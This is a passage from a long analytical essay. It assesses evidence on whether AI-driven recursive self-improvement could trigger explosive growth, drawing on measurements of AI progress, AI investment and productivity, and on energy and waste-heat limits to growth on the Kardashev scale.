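Thorstad next objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a serious problem for arguments about the intelligence of a single machine. The growth models avoid part of it, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same system. Whether gains look linear also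 depends on the scale used to measure them, as Ord's example of Elo ratings showed.

Physical limits are harder to dismiss. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits must eventually end any acceleration, but Erdil and Besiroglu note that most arguments from physical limits include no estimate of how much growth could happen first.

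Thorstad also asks for strong evidence because the singularity hypothesis is so extreme. In some versions, machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, within months or even days. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's case is strongest against the fastest scenarios and the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered. It is weaker against models that already include diminishing returns, which have to be tested by measurement.

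### Whether software can improve itself without more chips

The fastest scenarios rely on software, because companies can copy a better program to all their chips at once, while new chip factories take years to build. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

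Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as simpler models assume, enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one. No number of first-year students, Tadepalli argues, would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

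An explosion requires sufficient returns in both. Each time the total amount of past research doubles, efficiency must more than double. So must the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research. Tadepalli estimates the returns by comparing the growth of each quantity with the growth of research staff:

- **Efficiency:** AI efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.
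- **Capability:** The ratio is 3.45 with σ = 0.61. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 it would still be 1.9.

The estimate for efficiency matches the β of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software. The estimate for capability suggests that weak links may matter less in AI research than in the whole economy, because machines are taking over research tasks quickly. But this estimate is based on 96 software and research tasks, and it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Some short tasks, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing, may be harder to automate than longer ones.

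Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of one. The result mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Other estimates of the returns to software research are just as divided, with central values of 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models.

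These calculations include the computing that runs AI researchers, but not the computing needed for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models. The rest went mainly to experiments. If progress depends on experiments, a company with millions of digital researchers might have too few chips for most of them to run any.

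Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a lack of chips would not stop an explosion. When they account for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the elasticity of substitution falls to about 0, which means more researchers would add almost nothing without more chips. The data are too limited to choose between these results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

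Counting experiments as an input also changes the estimate for efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than research staff. If experiments accounted for half of all research input and the computing used for them grew at that rate, Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. More of past software progress would then be due to growing hardware, and progress on a fixed number of chips would slow down.

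The number of chips need not stay fixed for long, however. An AI company with better products earns more and can buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is obviously already active. It works more slowly than copying software, but it eases the shortage of computing power that might stop a growth explosion driven by software alone.

An acceleration could also be temporary. AI might greatly improve one part of a training process while another part stays the same, and the unimproved part would soon account for most of the total cost. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to produce growth spurts, which could look like the start of a singularity until the easy improvements ran out.

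Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not spread to the economy, as Ord's distinction between software and general capability suggests. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in other kinds of work might depend on data that are slow to collect.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They calculate a rise of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own), based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The loop is therefore still too weak to sustain acceleration. But the engineers' reports are a rough guide to productivity,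 and the effect has been getting stronger, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

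## Measured AI progress and its effect on the economy

Whether automated research leads to runaway progress depends on quantities that have to be measured, such as how much AI speeds up its own development. The data track AI capabilities, the inputs to AI (chips, electricity and money) and economic output, which can grow at different rates. By late 2026, capabilities were rising very fast and inputs were still growing exponentially, but economists had found only small effects on productivity.

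### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their capability by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR's researchers timed skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and gave AI systems the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any system had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

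Growth in the time horizon then sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its results. It also warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. The old seven-month doubling trend would have reached less than 7 hours by then, well below that limit.

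The 16-hour limit makes later progress hard to track. Extending the old trend from o3 to December 2026 gives a horizon of about 13 hours, and extending the faster one gives about 96 hours, but METR cannot use its tasks to reliably distinguish 20 hours from 96. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

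An AI with a long time horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's job for that long. METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at only a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Automatic grading can also overstate AI's ability. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic checks.

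### Why a score of 100% does not reveal a ceiling

Most AI tests give a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100. The score therefore follows an S-curve even if the ability behind it grows without limit. Suppose a system's odds of answering a question correctly double every six months. The table shows its scores on two tests, one with much harder questions.

| Year | Odds on the easier test | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
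|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 16 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 6 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 50% |

Between years 4 and 6, the odds of a correct answer rose sixteenfold on both tests, even though progress seems to end on the easier test and take off on the harder one. A plateau well below 100% would be more informative, provided that the remaining questions have correct answers and researchers keep improving the systems.

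The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year.

The index shows linear growth, while time horizons show exponential growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. This is a sound objection to inferring the shape of progress from either graph. It is somewhat weaker against comparisons of speed on a single scale, although the same gain in ability may add more points near the top of a scale than lower down.

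### Open problems in mathematics

Famous unsolved mathematical problems are a useful test of AI progress because mathematicians chose them long before AI could attempt them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) finds no precedent in the history of science for the months before December 2026, when AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. They included the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude models proved in November.

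The largest set of results came from OpenAI in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. It listed 63% of these as fully solved. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements by argument. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

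This is strong evidence that ability has risen, but the rise may be less sudden than it looks. If many problems are similarly difficult, a steadily improving system will solve few of them for years and then many in a short time, as the system in the table does on the harder test between years 2 and 6. Solutions to famous problems must also become rarer eventually, because those problems will run out.

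### How much AI speeds up AI research

A feedback loop needs AI to speed up the work of improving AI. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results: Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

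In the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, did not cause it. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

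Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Some acceleration seems likely, but a doubling at one company does not establish a doubling across the industry.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment.

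1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of it, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Because the size of the acceleration is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour. Labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
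3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This raises Cotra's estimate to about 10.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra's estimate is very uncertain because each step magnifies errors in the one before. If AI made software improve only 1.4 times as fast, the second step would give a speed-up of 2 times.

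Other measurements are less direct. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, finds that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. A controlled experiment would be better, but METR (2026) found in February that its own had become unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made AI look less useful than it is.

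Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch index, and put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15%. A tenfold speed-up would bring the loop close to that threshold. The gain per point depends on how quickly the speed-up built up. It is also 9% if this took two years of the index's recent growth, or 28 points, but 18%, above the threshold, if it took one year. The published evidence does not show which period is right.

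Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of model training. Ord's argument about constant speed-ups implies that a doubled pace leads to runaway growth only if the pace keeps rising.

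### Chips, electricity and money

Inputs to AI, such as computing power, are easier to measure than its ability. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still exponential, so the slowdown since 2023 is not a plateau.

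The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the increases at 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold respectively in a year, so the same amount of computing capacity supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Some of these trends cannot continue together for long. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued while total capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing would nearly double each year.

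Funding also limits the growth of computing power. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year, so increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires spending on chips to rise by about 68% a year. American investment in data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP. If it grew by 68% a year, it would reach about 18% of GDP in four years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP for 2025–2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway or electrification booms. Even that projection implies that spending growth will slow sharply.

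In the same projection, the United States completes 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. AI computing worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites to be as important to the expansion as better chips and models. Chip supply is also tight, and memory prices have risen.

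The five largest American builders are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. For the first time, this exceeds the cash their operations generate, so they increasingly depend on outside lenders and investors.

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Even if both rates stay constant, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises towards Anthropic's rate as its share increases, but never exceeds it.

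### Productivity and GDP

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists attribute about 0.73 percentage points of this growth to spending on AI. Imports of computers and parts alone reduced this contribution by 0.45 points.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates how much the boom has raised GDP by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the rise in data-centre investment above its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The extra spending was 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, increases the effect to about 0.6%.

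These figures measure only demand, so in Furman's simulation unused equipment would raise GDP just as much as equipment in use. The effect would reverse if the boom ended. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves any productivity gain out of the calculation.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of this analysis in June 2026, before the largest mathematical results, but those results would not have changed the figures. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects their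 ideas to become useful once people understand them.

National statistics would miss all but the largest effects at this stage. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares three studies that use similar formulas:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of income

Daron Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (20%), the share of those tasks that can be profitably automated within ten years (23%), the saving in labour costs on the automated tasks (27%) and labour's share of total costs (53.5%). This gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% for the same four numbers and get 6.8%. Anton Korinek and colleagues describe modest, substantial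 and extreme scenarios up to 2030.

Yearly growth in American TFP has had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points since the Second World War, mostly because of recessions and recoveries. If these fluctuations are independent from year to year, an increase of d percentage points in average growth takes (2 × 1.5/d)² years to reach two standard errors.

| Estimate | Extra TFP growth (points a year) | Years of data needed |
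|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 1,800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 | about 600 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 | 35 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 19 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 | 2 |

The lack of a visible AI effect is therefore evidence that the extreme scenario has not yet begun, but it is almost no evidence for or against the other scenarios.

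### Why output has not followed capability

One explanation is that adoption takes time. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity gains can also take time to appear in official statistics. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* notes that American productivity growth in 1996 was first estimated at 0.8% and later revised to 2.7%, so the internet boom was under way before the figures showed it. Forecasters had raised their ten-year forecast of productivity growth to 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending. In early 2026, that forecast was 1.8%.

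Another possible explanation is weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do. On Cotra's figures, making AI researchers ten times as fast only doubles the speed of AI progress, because experiments still need chips and good ideas become harder to find. Even the industry that uses AI most therefore loses much of the speedup, and construction or nursing, where more of the work is physical, would probably lose more.

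AI progress may also be on the early part of a sigmoid, with most of its gains still to come but a ceiling ahead. *METR Time Horizons* considers a scenario in which the fast growth of 2024–2025 fades in 2026 and returns to the seven-month doubling trend in 2027. This could happen if the fast growth came from expanding one kind of training faster than companies can sustain. METR's findings at Anthropic so far are evidence against this scenario. METR rejects a logistic curve for time horizons because it has seen no slowing, although the early part of such a curve would show hardly any.

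These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things for the next few years.

| Explanation | AI ability on new, harder tests | Productivity of firms that use AI heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keeps rising | Rises strongly, before the national figures do |
| Weak links | Keeps rising | Rises modestly, while costs shift to the remaining human tasks |
| Sigmoid | Slows even though inputs keep growing | Rises, then levels off |

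The most useful data would come from firms that have used AI heavily for several years. If their output per worker grows little even as AI improves, delay would be a poor explanation for the small gains. Data on AI's share of national income would also help. If weak links dominate, that share should eventually fall as AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful, as computers' share has since 2000. But it should rise in the first years of adoption whether or not weak links dominate, so the current growth in AI revenue does not show whether they do.

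Detecting a sigmoid requires distinguishing a limit on ability from a shortage of chips. If points on the Epoch index depended only on the logarithm of training compute, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.6-fold a year would cut the index's yearly gain from 14 points to about 8. A slowdown of that size would reflect the supply of chips, and only a larger one would suggest that the methods were reaching their limits.

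Even in a clear productivity boom, we could not immediately tell whether a singularity was coming, because a one-time increase in the growth rate, like the American one around 1930, initially looks the same as the start of explosive growth. Given the usual fluctuations in growth, it would take about 14 years to distinguish a constant growth rate from one that rises by 0.2 percentage points every year. If the rate rose by one percentage point every year, five years would be enough.

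## Energy limits and the time needed to reach Kardashev Type I

Electricity supply already limits how fast companies can build AI data centres. Over centuries, energy may limit growth of every kind, because a planet can get rid of only so much heat. In 2024, humanity used energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. That gives K = 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, but the distance to Type I depends on which power threshold defines it.

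Human energy use had already passed Kardashev's original Type I figure of 4 × 10^12 watts by 1965, when it was close to 5 × 10^12 watts. Sagan's Type I figure of 10^16 watts is about 500 times present use. According to *2060* (2022), Sagan took round figures of 10^26 watts for Type II and 10^36 watts for Type III and extended the same spacing down to Type I, so the figure isn't based on any property of the Earth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth, 1.74 × 10^17 watts, is about 8,600 times present use.

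### What sixty years of energy data can predict

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, the astronomer S. Gurovich fits a straight line and an exponential to world energy use from 1965 to 2024. The line rises by 0.244 TW a year, and the exponential grows by 2.01% a year. Each accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the data. The line scores 5.5 points better on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 18 points, so the data give no basis for choosing between the two curves, whose extrapolations differ enormously.

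| Growth from 2024 | Years to 10^16 W | Years to 1.74 × 10^17 W |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 210 | 310 |
| 2.01% a year (fitted exponential) | 310 | 450 |
| 1% a year | 620 | 910 |
| 0.244 TW a year (fitted line) | 41,000 | 710,000 |

The fitted exponential reaches Sagan's Type I around 2333. With linear growth, humanity would use 264 TW after a thousand years, thirteen times as much as today, but would reach only K = 0.84.

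The paper's analysis rejects only exponential growth at the fixed rate of 1% a year that Kardashev assumed, a narrower result than the "statistical falsification of exponential energy growth" in its subtitle. Gurovich also objects that a rising exponential cannot reproduce the falls in energy use in years such as 2009 and 2020. The same is true of a rising straight line, and either can describe a trend around which energy use fluctuates.

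Percentage growth in energy use may have slowed. Energy use rose from 4.95 to 20.16 TW over the period, an average of 2.4% a year. The fitted exponential is less steep because it has to match the high levels of recent decades, when growth was slower. If the linear fit is right, growth is now only 1.2% a year. The two projections should diverge fairly soon, since the linear fit gives about 26 TW in 2050 and the exponential about 34 TW.

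Jiang, Feng and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Great Filter* (2022), forecast fossil, nuclear and renewable energy separately and estimate that civilisation will reach Type I in 2371. In their model, fossil fuel use grows until 2030 and then falls to 1% of its peak by 2050, in line with international climate goals. Renewable energy grows by 2.17% a year, its average rate since 1971, and by 2050 supplies twice as much energy as nuclear power.

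These assumptions imply that energy use first falls steeply. If low-carbon sources grow by 2.17% a year from 2050 and reach 10^16 watts in 2371, they must start from about 10 TW, half of what the world uses now. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) quotes the researchers' warning that progress up the Kardashev scale may halt or reverse in the short term, and reports that they consider 2371 optimistic.

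Even so, the projected date for reaching Type I is only about 40 years later than the one from the simple exponential, because energy use growing at 2.17% a year recovers from a halving in 32 years. The details of the energy transition therefore hardly affect the date. It depends on growth staying near 2% for three centuries afterwards, and sixty years of data are weak evidence that it will.

The projected date for reaching Type I depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year, as it then did in Western economies. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* that this rate would have led to Type I by 2080. They get 2260 using 2.6% a year, the world average since 1850, and about 2330 using 2%, the average since 1975.

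Some published predictions are internally inconsistent. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, predict Type I in 2271 for a threshold of 2 × 10^17 watts. But in the same set of results, with the same growth rate for nuclear energy, humanity reaches the much lower threshold of 10^16 watts only in 2636.

Humanity may also never reach Type I. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that a logistic curve with a ceiling of 63 TW, about three times present use, also fits the historical data adequately, though they chose that ceiling arbitrarily as an illustration. On this curve, energy use levels off at K = 0.78. The historical data are therefore compatible with reaching Type I in three centuries, in 41,000 years or not at all.

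### How waste heat warms a planet

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a computer warms the room. A more efficient machine does more with each unit of energy, but that energy still becomes heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If people release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that much more.

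Averaged over the whole surface, day and night, the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. With that figure, the formula that Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive from this balance becomes

ΔT = T₀·[(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvins (15 °C) and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. Today's 20 TW, spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The extra greenhouse effect that people have caused is nearly 70 times as strong.

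At 10^16 watts, Q is about 20 watts per square metre. The bracket 1 + Q/238 is then 1.08, and its fourth root is 1.02, so the temperature rises by 2% of 288 kelvins, or nearly 6 °C. This would add to any greenhouse warming, and switching to carbon-free nuclear power would not prevent it. The last column below applies to solar energy, which adds less heat.

| Power used | Heat per square metre | Warming, nuclear or fossil energy | Warming, ideal black solar panels |
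|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 W (today) | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | under 0.01 °C |
| 10^15 W | 2 W | 0.6 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 10^16 W (Sagan's Type I) | 20 W | 5.8 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 2.2 × 10^16 W | 43 W | 12 °C | 4 °C |
| 1.74 × 10^17 W (all sunlight) | 341 W | 72 °C | 27 °C |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice that darkens the surface. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, the simulated warming was 20 to 50% greater. The values in the table are therefore probably too low.

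Several biological and physical limits lie near or somewhat above Type I. Studies that Balbi and Lingam cite suggest that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and other mammals. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet would start losing its water to space. By the formula, that much warming would take 8.8 × 10^16 watts from sources other than sunlight, roughly nine times Sagan's threshold.

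If energy use keeps growing by 2% a year, Mullan and Haqq-Misra expect waste heat to cause 12 °C of warming by 2370, about 40 years after civilisation reaches Type I. Reducing the heat that each activity releases by a factor of ten would be hard, and at that growth rate it would delay each date by only about 115 years. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years of the start of industrial growth.

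Solar energy adds less heat because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A solar panel turns part of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat when it is used. Panels cause extra warming only by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so perfectly black and efficient panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they supply.

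Real panels are less favourable. A black panel that turns a quarter of the light into electricity must absorb four watts for each watt it supplies, which adds about 1.2 watts of heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that panels add no heat if they reflect as much light as the surface they cover. The limit is then the area they need. Supplying 10^16 watts with such panels would take about 8% of the Earth's surface if they converted all the light they absorbed. If they converted a quarter of it, they would take about a third of the surface, which is more than all the Earth's land (29%).

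People could also offset waste heat by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. To cancel the heat of a nuclear-powered Type I civilisation, they would have to block about 8% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. If energy use continued to grow by 2% a year, they would have to block all of it about 125 years later.

### Whether growth can stop at Type I

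A civilisation could in principle use 10^16 watts for a very long time, because the Sun will shine for billions of years and the warming would stay constant once the planet had adjusted. Holding energy use at that level would be difficult. At 2% annual growth, energy use would take 40 years to rise from 10^16 watts to the level that causes 12 °C of warming, so a society that had grown for centuries would have about two generations to stop growing.

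A gentler path would require growth to slow much earlier. On a logistic curve that starts from today's energy use with 2% growth and has a ceiling of 10^16 watts, energy use reaches 10% of the ceiling in the 2220s, 50% around 2333 and 90% in the 2440s. Rising costs of cooling, land or damage could slow growth without anyone deliberately choosing a ceiling, but there is no particular reason for growth to level off at exactly Sagan's figure of 10^16 watts.

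Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a species whose energy use has grown exponentially: it keeps increasing its energy use until it makes its planet uninhabitable, it stops the growth, or it moves its energy use into space. Slower growth only delays this choice, but the delay can be very long. On Gurovich's linear trajectory, dangerous waste heat and Type I are both about 41,000 years away.

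*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) takes the opposite view, that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for a long-lived technological society. It argues that thermodynamics favours faster production of entropy (disorder), and that using more energy produces entropy faster. It extends two centuries of exponential growth to predict that by about 2600 humanity will use as much energy as the planet receives.

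This argument does not show that growth must continue. Under the second law of thermodynamics, every use of energy produces entropy, but the law does not require energy use to increase. Life on Earth has existed for about four billion years on a limited supply of sunlight. Human societies can also change behaviour that once seemed biologically fixed, as falling birth rates show.

### Whether value can grow without energy

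Living standards could keep rising even if energy use stopped growing. Universe Today's *When Will Humanity Become a Type I Civilization?* notes that efficient technology, such as low-power computers, lets people hold their energy use steady or reduce it as technology advances. An advanced civilisation might never need to reach Type I.

Output has so far grown faster than energy use, but its growth has still required more energy. World output rose about 2.7-fold between 1990 and 2019 in the series Roodman used, an average of 3.5% a year. Energy use rose 1.6-fold over the same years on Gurovich's straight line. Output per unit of energy therefore rose about 1.8% a year. It would have had to rise about twice as fast for the same growth with no increase in energy use.

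Energy could also become one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links. If it accounts for 5% of GDP and its supply and efficiency stay the same, output could rise at most 3.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, or 20-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, however productive everything else became. After that, output could grow only as fast as energy efficiency improved.

Many activities, such as melting a tonne of steel or lifting a load, need a minimum amount of energy whatever machine is used. In computing, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) reviews proposals to rate civilisations by how much they compute with their energy, or by the smallest objects they can manipulate, instead of by power alone.

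Gurovich proposes a measure of this kind, world energy use divided by the number of calculations that the Bitcoin network performs. (Bitcoin is a digital currency secured by computers that repeat one standard calculation.) The ratio fell by 14 orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, but this is poor evidence that economies can do without energy. World energy use changed by only about 30% over those years, so the growing number of calculations caused almost all of the fall. That number rose partly because people connected many more machines to the network.

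How long better efficiency could sustain growth depends mainly on whether that growth is exponential or linear. If people eventually learned to obtain a million times as much value from each joule, exponential growth of 2% a year would use up the improvement in about 700 years. Even a billionfold improvement would last only about 1,050 years. Linear growth that adds 2% of today's output each year would take 50 million years to use up the millionfold improvement.

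Value may have no physical limit, since no law of physics determines how much people can value a song or a mathematical proof. But people also need food, warmth and transport, which all require energy. Total value could grow forever on constant energy only if people came to care more and more about things that need almost none. This is possible, but a few decades of falling energy use per dollar cannot show that the decline would continue for thousands of years.

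### Limits beyond the Earth

A civilisation that wants more energy than its planet can tolerate has to move some of its activity elsewhere. Balbi and Lingam suggest it could collect energy and release heat in open space or on lifeless worlds. At present growth rates, it would have to do this within centuries. They cite estimates that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, and that reaching nearby stars with chemical rockets would take about as long. The first step would therefore have to be industry in space around the Sun, with most people probably still living on Earth.

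The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Energy use growing by 2.01% a year would reach that level around the year 3550. If energy use grew linearly, reaching it would take more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe, and the Sun would burn out long before then.

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, interpret the Kardashev scale as a set of limits rather than a path that civilisations follow. The starlight available within a region sets what they call its luminosity limit. A civilisation that lives on starlight can never reach this limit, because every conversion wastes some energy. They also doubt that energy use and expansion must go together. In several of their ten scenarios for the next thousand years, civilisation spreads across the solar system, but it passes Type I in only one.

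A civilisation could exceed the luminosity limit by extracting energy from a star's matter, for example by letting gas fall onto a very dense object. The final limit is then the energy contained in the star's mass, given by E = mc². The Sun will release less than 0.1% of this energy as light during its main lifetime. Even with perfect conversion, however, energy use growing by 2% a year would consume the Sun's entire mass about 1,300 years after passing the Sun's present output.
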